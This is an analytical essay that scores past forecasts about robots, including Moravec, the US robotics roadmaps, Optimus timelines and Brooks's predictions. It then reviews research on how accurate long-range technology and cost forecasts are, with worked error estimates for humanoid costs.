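Joseph Engelberger's company, Unimation, sold the first industrial robots, and in the 1980s he moved on to robots for hospitals and homes. His HelpMate robots were carrying meals and records along hospital corridors by about 1990. He also spent years trying to raise money for a two-armed robot to look after old people at home. He thought engineers could build it with existing technology, but he died in 2015 without seeing one.

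In *Scientific American* in 1999, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that by 2010 person-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected a second generation around 2020 that would be as clever as a mouse and could be trained. Robots would match the mental abilities of monkeys around 2030 and of humans by 2040.

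Robot vacuums arrived early, in 2002, but they were small discs that could do nothing else. No robot on sale in 2010 did the other tasks on the list. Moravec based his dates on computing power, which grew faster than he expected. He thought a mouse-like robot needed a computer capable of 100,000 million instructions per second, and ordinary desktop computers reached that speed around 2011, nine years earlier than he forecast. The robots still didn't arrive on time, so computing power can't have been the only bottleneck.

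In a 2007 article called "A Robot in Every Home", Bill Gates compared robotics to the computer industry thirty years earlier. The comparison was popular, and NIST's *Manufacturing* (2011), a paper from the US standards agency, used it to argue for research funding. Taken literally, it means robots in 2026 should be as common as computers were in 1996, when about a third of American homes had one. Only robot vacuums are anywhere near that common.

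Gates gave no date of his own but cited two from others. South Korea's government hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, which didn't happen. The Japanese Robot Association expected personal robots to be a $50 billion-a-year business by 2025. Household purchases of 30 million robot vacuums and lawnmowers a year at $300 each would total $9 billion.

Forecasts of the number of robots were somewhat more accurate. EUROP (2009), a European robotics group, printed an industry forecast that the number of robots in the world would grow from 6.5 million in 2007 to 18 million in 2011. Judging by later sales figures, the total seems to have fallen a few million short. Most of the growth came from robot vacuum cleaners and toys.

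Forecasts of what robots would do for people are harder to meet. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, which American researchers presented in 2009, predicted that robots would affect daily life at least as much as the internet had "over the next decade or two". Robots had not had that effect by the end of the first decade, in 2019, and the second ends in 2029.

### The roadmap's steps towards a human-like hand

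The same project also set dated goals for parts of a robot, which are easier to score. *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009) describes four workshops with more than 140 people from companies, national laboratories and universities. The second edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), drew on more than 160 people and set three steps towards a hand as capable as a person's.

| Due | What the hand should be able to do | Result by December 2026 |
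|---|---|---|
| 2018 | With few independent joints, grasp objects reliably with the whole hand | Mostly met |
| 2023 | With ten or more independent joints, do the same and some dexterous manipulation | Met in laboratories |
| 2028 | With close to human touch density, handle the objects that factory workers handle | Very unlikely to be met |

Whether hands met the first step depends on what "reliably" means. The one-motor Pisa/IIT SoftHand could grasp objects of many shapes well before 2018. But according to *Dexterous Manipulation for Manufacturing Applications Workshop* (Falco, Marvel and Messina, 2013), Mark Lewandowski of Procter & Gamble asked for a gripper that was more than 99% reliable and failed only once every 200 to 300 minutes. The company's workers were putting bottles of every shape onto conveyors by hand.

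The second condition is far stricter than the first. A gripper that handles one bottle every two seconds handles 6,000 in 200 minutes, so to fail only about once in that time it would need a 99.98% success rate. Ambi's parcel sorters succeed about 99.4% of the time and drop a parcel roughly every 20 minutes.

The joint count in the second step was hardly a forecast, because the Shadow hand, with its 20 independent joints, already existed in 2013. The remaining challenge was to get such a hand to manipulate something. OpenAI got a Shadow hand to turn a block in its fingers in 2018 and a Rubik's cube in 2019, four years ahead of schedule. On the hardest scrambles, it finished the cube only about 20% of the time.

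Decades earlier, engineers had already reached the touch density that makes the third step sound the most futuristic. According to Lepora, a human fingertip has about 330 touch receptors per square centimetre. In the 1980s a Welsh company sold a camera-based sensor with more than 28,000 sensing elements in the same area. The hard part is getting a hand to use such a sensor all day on whatever a factory worker picks up.

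With fifteen months to go, humanoids in manufacturing are at the proof-of-concept stage and the best hands wear out within months. *Survey of Industrial Manipulation Technologies for Autonomous Assembly Applications* (Bostelman and Falco, 2012) found no practical universal robot hand on sale, and IEEE Spectrum's assessment of human-sized hands in 2026 is not much better.

In *A Roadmap to Progress Measurement Science in Robot Dexterity and Manipulation*, Falco, Marvel and Messina (2014) quoted the steps in full and planned NIST's tests of robot hands around them. They also noted that many had once expected assembly to be the main job of industrial robots, but that people still did most of it.

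Updating a roadmap can easily keep its long-range goals from ever falling due. According to the Computing Community Consortium, the first edition came out in 2009 and was updated in 2013, 2016 and 2020. The first edition also had goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. If the editors carry a 15-year goal over unchanged into the next edition, its due date moves several years later, and nobody has to admit that it slipped. The roadmap's backers also wanted research money. They presented the first edition to members of Congress, and it led to a national funding programme. The 2013 edition's 15-year vision for factories depends on "appropriate investments".

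The 2013 edition also made predictions about self-driving vehicles, and these show how easy it is to judge a forecast too early. In 2016 UC San Diego announced that self-driving cars had "far outpaced" the edition's predictions, but its prediction for 2018 proved too optimistic. The manufacturing chapter had predicted that by then vehicles would drive in any modern town or city with well-lit, marked roads, about as safely as a person. Nobody had such a vehicle in 2018. The prediction for 2023 added unpaved roads, but at the end of 2026 driverless taxis still serve only certain cities.

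Individual forecasts about hands did no better than the committee's. In 2010 the US military research agency DARPA hired companies to develop a pair of general-purpose robot hands by mid-2014. Robohub's *DARPA to develop multi-purpose hand* (2010) quotes the agency's Robert Mandelbaum as expecting "a flood" of commercial uses. Few followed, though one hand from the programme led to a company that makes warehouse picking machines. The article also gives the hypothetical example of a robot unzipping a duffel bag and rummaging for a particular object. Sixteen years later, researchers were still testing whether a robot could take a marker out of an opaque bag.

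Rich Mahoney, who ran robotics at the research institute SRI, forecast in April 2015 that cheap robots with dexterous hands, able to do agile assembly, would be available "within five years or so". His targets, listed in Robohub's *Manufacturing next-generation robotic manipulation* (2015), included an industrial arm for $5,000 or less. He had some basis for his prices, because his team had already built a hand with 12 degrees of freedom whose parts would cost about $500 at volume. Cheap jointed hands appeared several years late, but the agile assembly he forecast did not follow. Mahoney also wrote that design, programming and installation could make up 80% or more of the cost of using a robot. Ani Kelkar of McKinsey gives the same share today, so a decade of cheaper arms doesn't seem to have changed it.

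### Touch, always a few years away

Touch sensing has the longest record of expert forecasts of any part of the robot. In 1982 Leon Harmon, a pioneer of computer vision, published a survey of more than 50 researchers and executives. Ninety per cent felt strongly that the next generation of robots needed touch, and one executive thought touch would expand the market for robot arms about tenfold.

Harmon ranked jobs by how hard they were and how much they would pay, and concluded that touch could make nine of them commercially feasible in the 1980s, with the largest returns in factories. He also thought solving a hard job such as assembly would solve the easier ones. Lepora, who studied nearly 150 reviews of the field, finds that factories still make very little use of touch. Robots now inspect parts and pick and place them to some extent, but they use cameras or wrist force sensors, and assembly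 remains unsolved.

One chief engineer Harmon surveyed correctly predicted how robots would develop in the 1980s. The engineer told him that sensors weren't the key in the near future, and that robots needed better electronic control using existing parts, such as strain gauges and limit switches.

By 1989 reviewers were admitting that touch had made no significant contribution in factories. Lepora calls the period from 1995 to 2009 a winter, because fewer reviews appeared even though submissions to the main robotics conference more than doubled, from under 900 to over 2,100. He suspects that a realistic view of the difficulties discouraged people, and he points out that years of work had produced many kinds of sensor but none that was clearly the best.

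In 1999 and 2000, reviewers still expected touch sensing to succeed, but in surgery, health care and food processing instead of factories. The forecast for surgery was wrong for a long time, as the da Vinci robot shows. In 2008 Mark Cutkosky and two colleagues wrote that touch sensing "always seems to be a few years away from widespread utility".

Price doesn't explain why robots have been slow to adopt touch sensing. In the mid-1980s a commercial touch sensor cost $2,000 to $4,000 ($6,000 to $12,000 in 2025 money), while a simple one now costs $5. If price had been the main obstacle, touch sensing should have spread by now.

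Research on touch has grown quickly since 2010, and Lepora thinks the technology could reach widespread commercial use in the period that began in 2025. He has better grounds than Harmon had, because neural networks can now learn from data to infer the shape and force that caused a sensor's signal, which engineers used to struggle to do. Still, as he knows, experts were making the same forecast in 1982.

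### Laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks. Three of the tasks needed a robot body. For each task, the table gives the median date by which the researchers thought a machine would have an even chance of doing it.

| Task | Median date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but apparently not that fast |
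| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | About 2024 | No known success |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 | Robots became fast enough in 2026 |

The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 finished in about 50 minutes, averaging just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres. The human record for a 5-kilometre road race is about 12 minutes 50 seconds, so the robot averaged almost a minute less per 5 kilometres, over a race about four times as long.

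The researchers expected robots to master laundry first and the race last, but the opposite happened. At the time, laundry seemed to be a solved problem that only needed speeding up. A robot at Berkeley had folded a pile of towels it had never seen before in 2010, taking about 25 minutes for each. Walking seemed much further off, because in 2015, the year before the survey, humanoids at a DARPA contest kept falling over while trying to open doors and climb stairs.

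The closest result for LEGO is probably a 2025 video from Generalist in which a robot copies a small structure that a person has just built from a few bricks. But a LEGO set may have hundreds of pieces, and the robot would have to follow the printed instructions.

The same researchers predicted dates that were too late for work that doesn't require a body. They expected that in about 2026 a machine would be able to write a high-school history essay that earned a high grade, but students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT by early 2023. The researchers also had little to gain from predicting any particular date for folding laundry, so a conflict of interest can't explain why they got that forecast wrong.

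Later surveys suggest that such opinions are too unstable to be of much use in predicting a date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for the full automation of every human occupation, including the physical ones, moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk has made enough predictions about when Optimus will reach various stages that their overall accuracy can be checked. He made the earlier ones at company events and on investor calls.

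| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production of the first version, hopefully in 2023 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Perhaps sales to outside customers by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful work by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Missed, barring a surprise this month |
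| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

He often hedged. In April 2024 he called his dates guesses, and he said only that Tesla had a shot at production in 2023. But his misses were all in the same direction, which wouldn't happen if the guesses were merely uncertain.

The predicted wait for outside sales barely changed for almost two years. It was 20 months in April 2024, about the same in January 2025, and 23 months in January 2026. Musk's latest date, from December 2026, is about a year away. Tesla now also has a production line, which it didn't have when he made most of the earlier forecasts. So this date deserves more weight than the earlier ones did, although Tesla is still having trouble with the hand.

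The one forecast that clearly came true was for a prototype, which had to walk across a stage and wave.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel. He promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. He predicted that each development would happen by a given year, would not happen before a given year, or would not happen in his lifetime. As the dates pass, he marks his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

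These are some of the entries about robots and driverless cars, with a result for each that may differ from his own.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot taking a parcel from a vehicle and putting it inside a house | 2025 | Seems correct |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | 2026 | Debatable |
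| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major American city | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |

Whether several of these forecasts were right depends on their exact wording. In 2019 Ford and Agility Robotics filmed a Digit robot climbing out of a van and leaving a parcel on a doorstep. This did not disprove Brooks's prediction, because he had specified that the parcel must go inside the front door. Four-legged robots could climb household stairs by the late 2010s, but nobody seems to have tested one in enough homes to show that it could cope with almost any home.

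Brooks's taxi forecast is the clearest example of one that underestimated the pace of progress. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. Brooks could argue that the service doesn't take people "anywhere", since riders are sometimes asked to walk to a better stopping place, but a customer would probably say the forecast was wrong.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can also make a technically correct one look better than it was. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. At the start of 2021 he counted this as correct, citing coverage in *The Economist*. The stories did exist, but deep learning was about to have its most successful years, and anyone who had acted on the prediction would have lost a great deal of money.

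A bigger problem is that a no-earlier-than prediction is easy to get right. For example, it has always been safe to predict that robots won't do all the housework before 2027. If someone makes ten such predictions, each about a technology with a 10% chance of arriving before the given date, nine will come true on average, even if the forecaster knows only that new technology tends to be late.

In 2018, Brooks was right to expect delays when much of the industry didn't. General Motors was planning to launch a driverless taxi service in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise didn't carry paying passengers without a driver until 2022. Brooks's prediction deserves more credit because well-informed people disagreed with it, though he expected the delays to last longer than they did.

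His forecast about hands is more useful than most of the others because it gives both an earliest and a latest date, so it can prove wrong in either direction. He wrote that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and no later than 2040, adding that he hoped so. In July 2026 he closed the tables, 24 years early, but he kept the 2030 date for hands, and anyone can still check it.

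Brooks's caution may come partly from experience. He co-founded Rethink Robotics, whose two-armed robot Baxter came out in 2012 for $22,000. Factory workers could program it by showing it what to do. The 2013 edition of *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* presented Baxter as an example of how the economics of automation were changing, but Rethink closed in 2018.

### What separates the hits from the misses

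The forecasts show a fairly clear pattern when sorted by the robot's task and by whether it had to do that task once or every day.

| What the forecast required | On time or early | Late or missed |
|---|---|---|
| A component | Moravec's computers | Mahoney's cheap hands |
| A demonstration of moving around | The 5-kilometre race, Musk's prototype | None |
| A demonstration of handling objects | The roadmap's hand steps for 2018 and 2023 | Laundry at shop speed, any LEGO set |
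| Moving around in everyday use | Taxis within one city | Driving in any town or city |
| Handling varied objects in everyday use | None | Harmon's factory jobs, Moravec's chores, DARPA's flood, Mahoney's agile assembly, Musk's factory robots |

The forecasts in the last row matter most for general-purpose robots, and none of them came true on time. The forecasters included several roboticists, an industrialist and a military research manager, and they wrote at very different times.

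Forecasts that used the word "any" also nearly always failed. A car that works in any city is much harder to build than a taxi that works in one mapped city, and a robot that folds whatever comes out of the basket is much harder to build than one that folds T-shirts on a familiar table. Forecasters who didn't specify how broad the ability would be could usually claim some success.

This list can't show how often robot forecasts come true in general. People remember Simon's forecast because it was so wrong, while a correct forecast in 1995 that welding robots would get slightly cheaper would be easy to overlook. The categories are also easier to see afterwards. In 2016, a forecaster who knew that handling objects was harder than walking would have done well on laundry, but most of the AI researchers in the survey evidently didn't believe this.

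There is also no simple way to correct for the optimism. So far, 61 years have passed since Simon's twenty-year forecast, more than eleven since Mahoney's five-year forecast, and more than ten since the survey's forecast of five and a half years for laundry. None of the three has come true. Doubling the length of every forecast would have moved Simon's date to 2005 and Mahoney's to 2025, both still too early, but it would have moved the 5-kilometre race to about 2040, fourteen years too late.

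## How well long-range technology forecasts do in general

Famous failures like Herbert Simon's are a poor sample of technology forecasts, but a few researchers have gathered large sets of old forecasts and scored all of them. Long-range forecasts scored 76% in one study and 14% in another. The results differ mainly because the researchers used different standards for counting a forecast as right.

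### Whether and when

The higher figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, by Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from works, including a novel, that five authors published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast got full marks if anyone in the world had built and successfully tested the system, had put it on sale, or was using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

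That is a generous test. One forecast was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew. Six of the eight scientists who assessed it gave it full marks, although no army routinely used crewless tanks.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked whether each technology arrived close to the predicted year. As Kott and Perconti describe the rule, a forecast counted as right if its error was no more than 30% of its horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it names. A forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would count as right if the event happened between 2033 and 2039. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were right, but only 14% of those with longer horizons were. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allows them much larger errors, while a two-year forecast has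 to be right to within about seven months.

If a technology arrived ten years earlier than forecast, the forecast would count as a success in the first study and probably as a failure in the second. The first result is therefore mildly encouraging for someone who wants to know whether general-purpose robots will exist by 2050, but the second is more relevant to anyone planning around a particular year.

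Fye and colleagues also tested which of nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

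In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but every other field, including aerospace, scored below about 50%. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computers because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave them a trend to extend.

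Expertise seems to do little to make technology forecasts more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were on the way. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. This is a problem for the debate about robots, in which every side quotes roboticists. The findings don't much favour sceptics either, because predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were the least accurate, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts about what robots will do to jobs or the economy.

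### Panels and famous futurists

A Delphi survey pools expert opinion by having experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. Kott and Perconti cite one from 1981 about mental health care in 2011. The panel predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and it was right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right only about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some ability to predict these developments.

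Since 1971, Japan's government has run much larger Delphi surveys about every five years, asking thousands of experts when particular technologies will arrive. In later reviews, it has judged most of the early topics to be at least partly realised. As with the crewless tank, how accurate the forecasts look depends a lot on how much credit partial success gets.

Individual futurists have a mixed record. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how the firm Arb Research scored the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. Arb searched 475 files, which covered about a third of their non-fiction. The table gives its results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most of these didn't say when they would come true, so Arb usually assumed the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

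| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous ones | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The writers differed much more on predictions that Arb rated as difficult, meaning those that went beyond existing trends or were oddly detailed. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Asimov also did well on robots. He wrote in 1964 that in 2014 they would exist but be neither common nor very good.

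Karnofsky concludes that the three writers' record was fine, given how little effort they put into forecasting. That conclusion is reasonable for Asimov, but Karnofsky isn't a neutral judge, because he uses it to defend his own long-range claims about AI.

He also reports on predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one, so Kurzweil did much worse when forecasting twice as far ahead. Kurzweil himself counted 86% of his 2009 predictions as correct, which is another reason to have someone other than the forecaster score the predictions.

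### Why these records are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that he could learn little from most past forecasts of ten years or more. The first difficulty is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Scorers could disagree about whether a welding arm counts as a menial service or a chess computer as a high-IQ machine.

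Even a precise forecast is hard to judge if it doesn't state a probability. Being right half the time is fine for a forecaster who was 50% confident but terrible for one who was 95% confident. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser takes Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" to mean 90% to 95%, which would make their forecasts badly overconfident.

It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, and the same is true of Brooks's no-earlier-than predictions. The usual remedy is to compare forecasters with a simple rule or a random guess, but old forecasts rarely allow a fair comparison. Fye and colleagues concluded that long-range forecasts did worse than guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their version of a random guess convincing.

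Most long-range forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known forecasting exercises had apparently never been checked by the people who ran or funded them. People who argue about forecasting then pick whichever prescient or absurd examples support their view. Scoring every forecast in an old book avoids this selection, but the book may have survived because some of its forecasts came true.

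The best-designed studies mostly cover short horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts precise questions with fixed answers, so he could compare their accuracy with chance. But the "long-term" forecasts he had scored by 2005 mostly ran three to five years. Their accuracy had declined towards chance, though less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the result.

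### Extrapolating costs

Cost forecasts avoid many of these problems because costs are numbers recorded every year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the early years of data, forecast the later years and measured the error, a method called hindcasting. The learning-rate rule, which ties cost to cumulative output, did best, closely followed by a rule in which cost falls by the same percentage every year.

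The two rules perform alike because output usually grows exponentially, so it doubles at fairly regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when one rule gives a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount. Switching rules is therefore unlikely to correct a bad forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

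y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The shocks have variance K². A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that trend τ years into the future. This forecast has two sources of error.

1. The future shocks add up. If they are independent, τ years of shocks have a variance of K²τ.
2. The estimate of μ is itself slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/m.

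Adding them gives:

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a ten-year forecast based on two yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/2 = 60. With twenty yearly changes, it is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is twice as large with two changes as with twenty.

This assumes that the forecaster already knows K. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the same data, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This formula only works with more than three changes. With five, the factor is 2 and the result is again 60, so a forecast from five years of changes with an unknown K is no better than one from two years with a known K.

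Unitree's accounts show only two yearly changes in its cost per humanoid. The cost fell by an average of about 8.5% a year, to 61,300 yuan in 2025. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 25,000 yuan in 2035. But if the yearly shocks are as large as they were for solar panels (K = 0.15), one standard error is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. That gives a range of about 8,000 to 81,000 yuan, the top of which is above the 2025 cost. With data on twenty yearly changes instead of two, the range would be about 14,000 to 45,000 yuan.

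Even the wider range is probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested their method with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the formula described the errors well. Few other methods of forecasting technology give an error range that anyone has tested so thoroughly.

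But these technologies had already been on sale for years. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Nobody can be sure yet whether the cost of humanoids will clearly fall.

Experts don't necessarily do better than these simple models. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The models' middle estimates were closer than the experts', and the actual cost fell inside the models' ranges much more often. Both the models and the experts underestimated progress for nearly all the technologies.

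Forecasts about hardware aren't always too optimistic. Solar panels did better than expected and nuclear plants did worse. Both technologies worked long before most of these forecasts.

### The recent record in AI

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress, while most forecasts about robots have overestimated it. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed a year and a half of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies had expected too much, and not by a lot.

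The errors varied in size. Superforecasters were fairly close when they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026; by Todd's count, it reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they had scored 94% by September.

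This is good evidence that people underestimated AI, but weaker evidence about how good any group is at forecasting. If AI as a whole progresses faster than expected, dozens of forecasts fail together, so they count as far fewer independent tests. The superforecasters also earned their reputations mainly on short-range questions. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, had horizons of one to six months.

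### Whether robots resemble software or hardware

Costs have fallen at very different rates for different products. The table uses averages from Farmer and Lafond, and the period they cover varies by product.

| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | −44% | About 1 year |
| Transistors | −39% | About 1½ years |
| Solar panels | −10% | About 7 years |
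| Cars (US) | −8% | About 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | About 17 years |
| Electric cookers | −2% | About 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Cost rose |

If a robot's cost fell as fast as that of transistors, it would go from $50,000 to $20,000 in less than two years. At the rate for solar panels it would take about nine years, and at the rate for cars about eleven. Humanoids seem much more like cars than transistors, since Unitree spends far more on shaped parts than on electronics. They could still get cheaper faster than cars did for a few years, because output is growing quickly from a small base.

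A robot's policy is software, though, so the record in AI is probably the better guide to it. OpenAI's models got much better at the simulated humanoid test within three months. Someone who expects planning and scene recognition to improve at the pace of ordinary machinery will probably underestimate progress, as Todd's forecasters did. A finger gear that wears out in six weeks is more like the vehicles and weapons that Kott and Perconti's forecasters found harder to predict.

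The two records therefore apply to different bottlenecks. If the control policy is the main bottleneck, forecasters who extend the trends of the past decade may predict a date that is years too late. If the hand is, AI's surprising progress in mathematics shouldn't change the expected date much. The arm and battery are somewhere in between, because better control software can get more work out of the same motor.

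### Which forecasts deserve more trust

A forecast of what a humanoid will cost in 2030 deserves more trust than a forecast of when one will be able to clean any kitchen. Forecasters can extend past costs and use a formula to estimate the error, although the range is very wide when they have only two yearly changes to work from. The ability to clean any kitchen doesn't exist yet, so there is no trend in it to measure. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are a partial substitute, but researchers usually replace the tasks once robots get good at them.

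Forecasts about parts also tend to be safer than forecasts about whole machines. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* was poor at picking breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching for rapidly improving components instead. A whole machine is harder to predict because it needs every part to be ready. Suppose a general-purpose robot needs five advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2032. If they are independent, the chance of having all five is 33% (0.8⁵). They probably aren't, since better AI would help with several at once, so the chance would be higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

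Short-range forecasts deserve more trust, as Fye and colleagues and Kurzweil's record suggest, and they can also be checked sooner. Elon Musk's date of late 2027 for a very useful robot can be checked within about a year, while Rodney Brooks's forecast about profitable humanoids may not be settled until late 2035.

A single year tells a reader very little unless it comes with a probability. The Metaculus forecast for a household robot, made in October 2025, had a median of August 2032, but the middle half of its distribution spanned more than nine years. If the distribution is a smooth curve, the forecasters gave only about a 25% chance that the robot would arrive between roughly August 2030 and September 2034. By the rule that Fye and colleagues used, the median would count as a successful forecast only if the robot arrived in that range, which extends 30% of the forecast horizon on either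 side.
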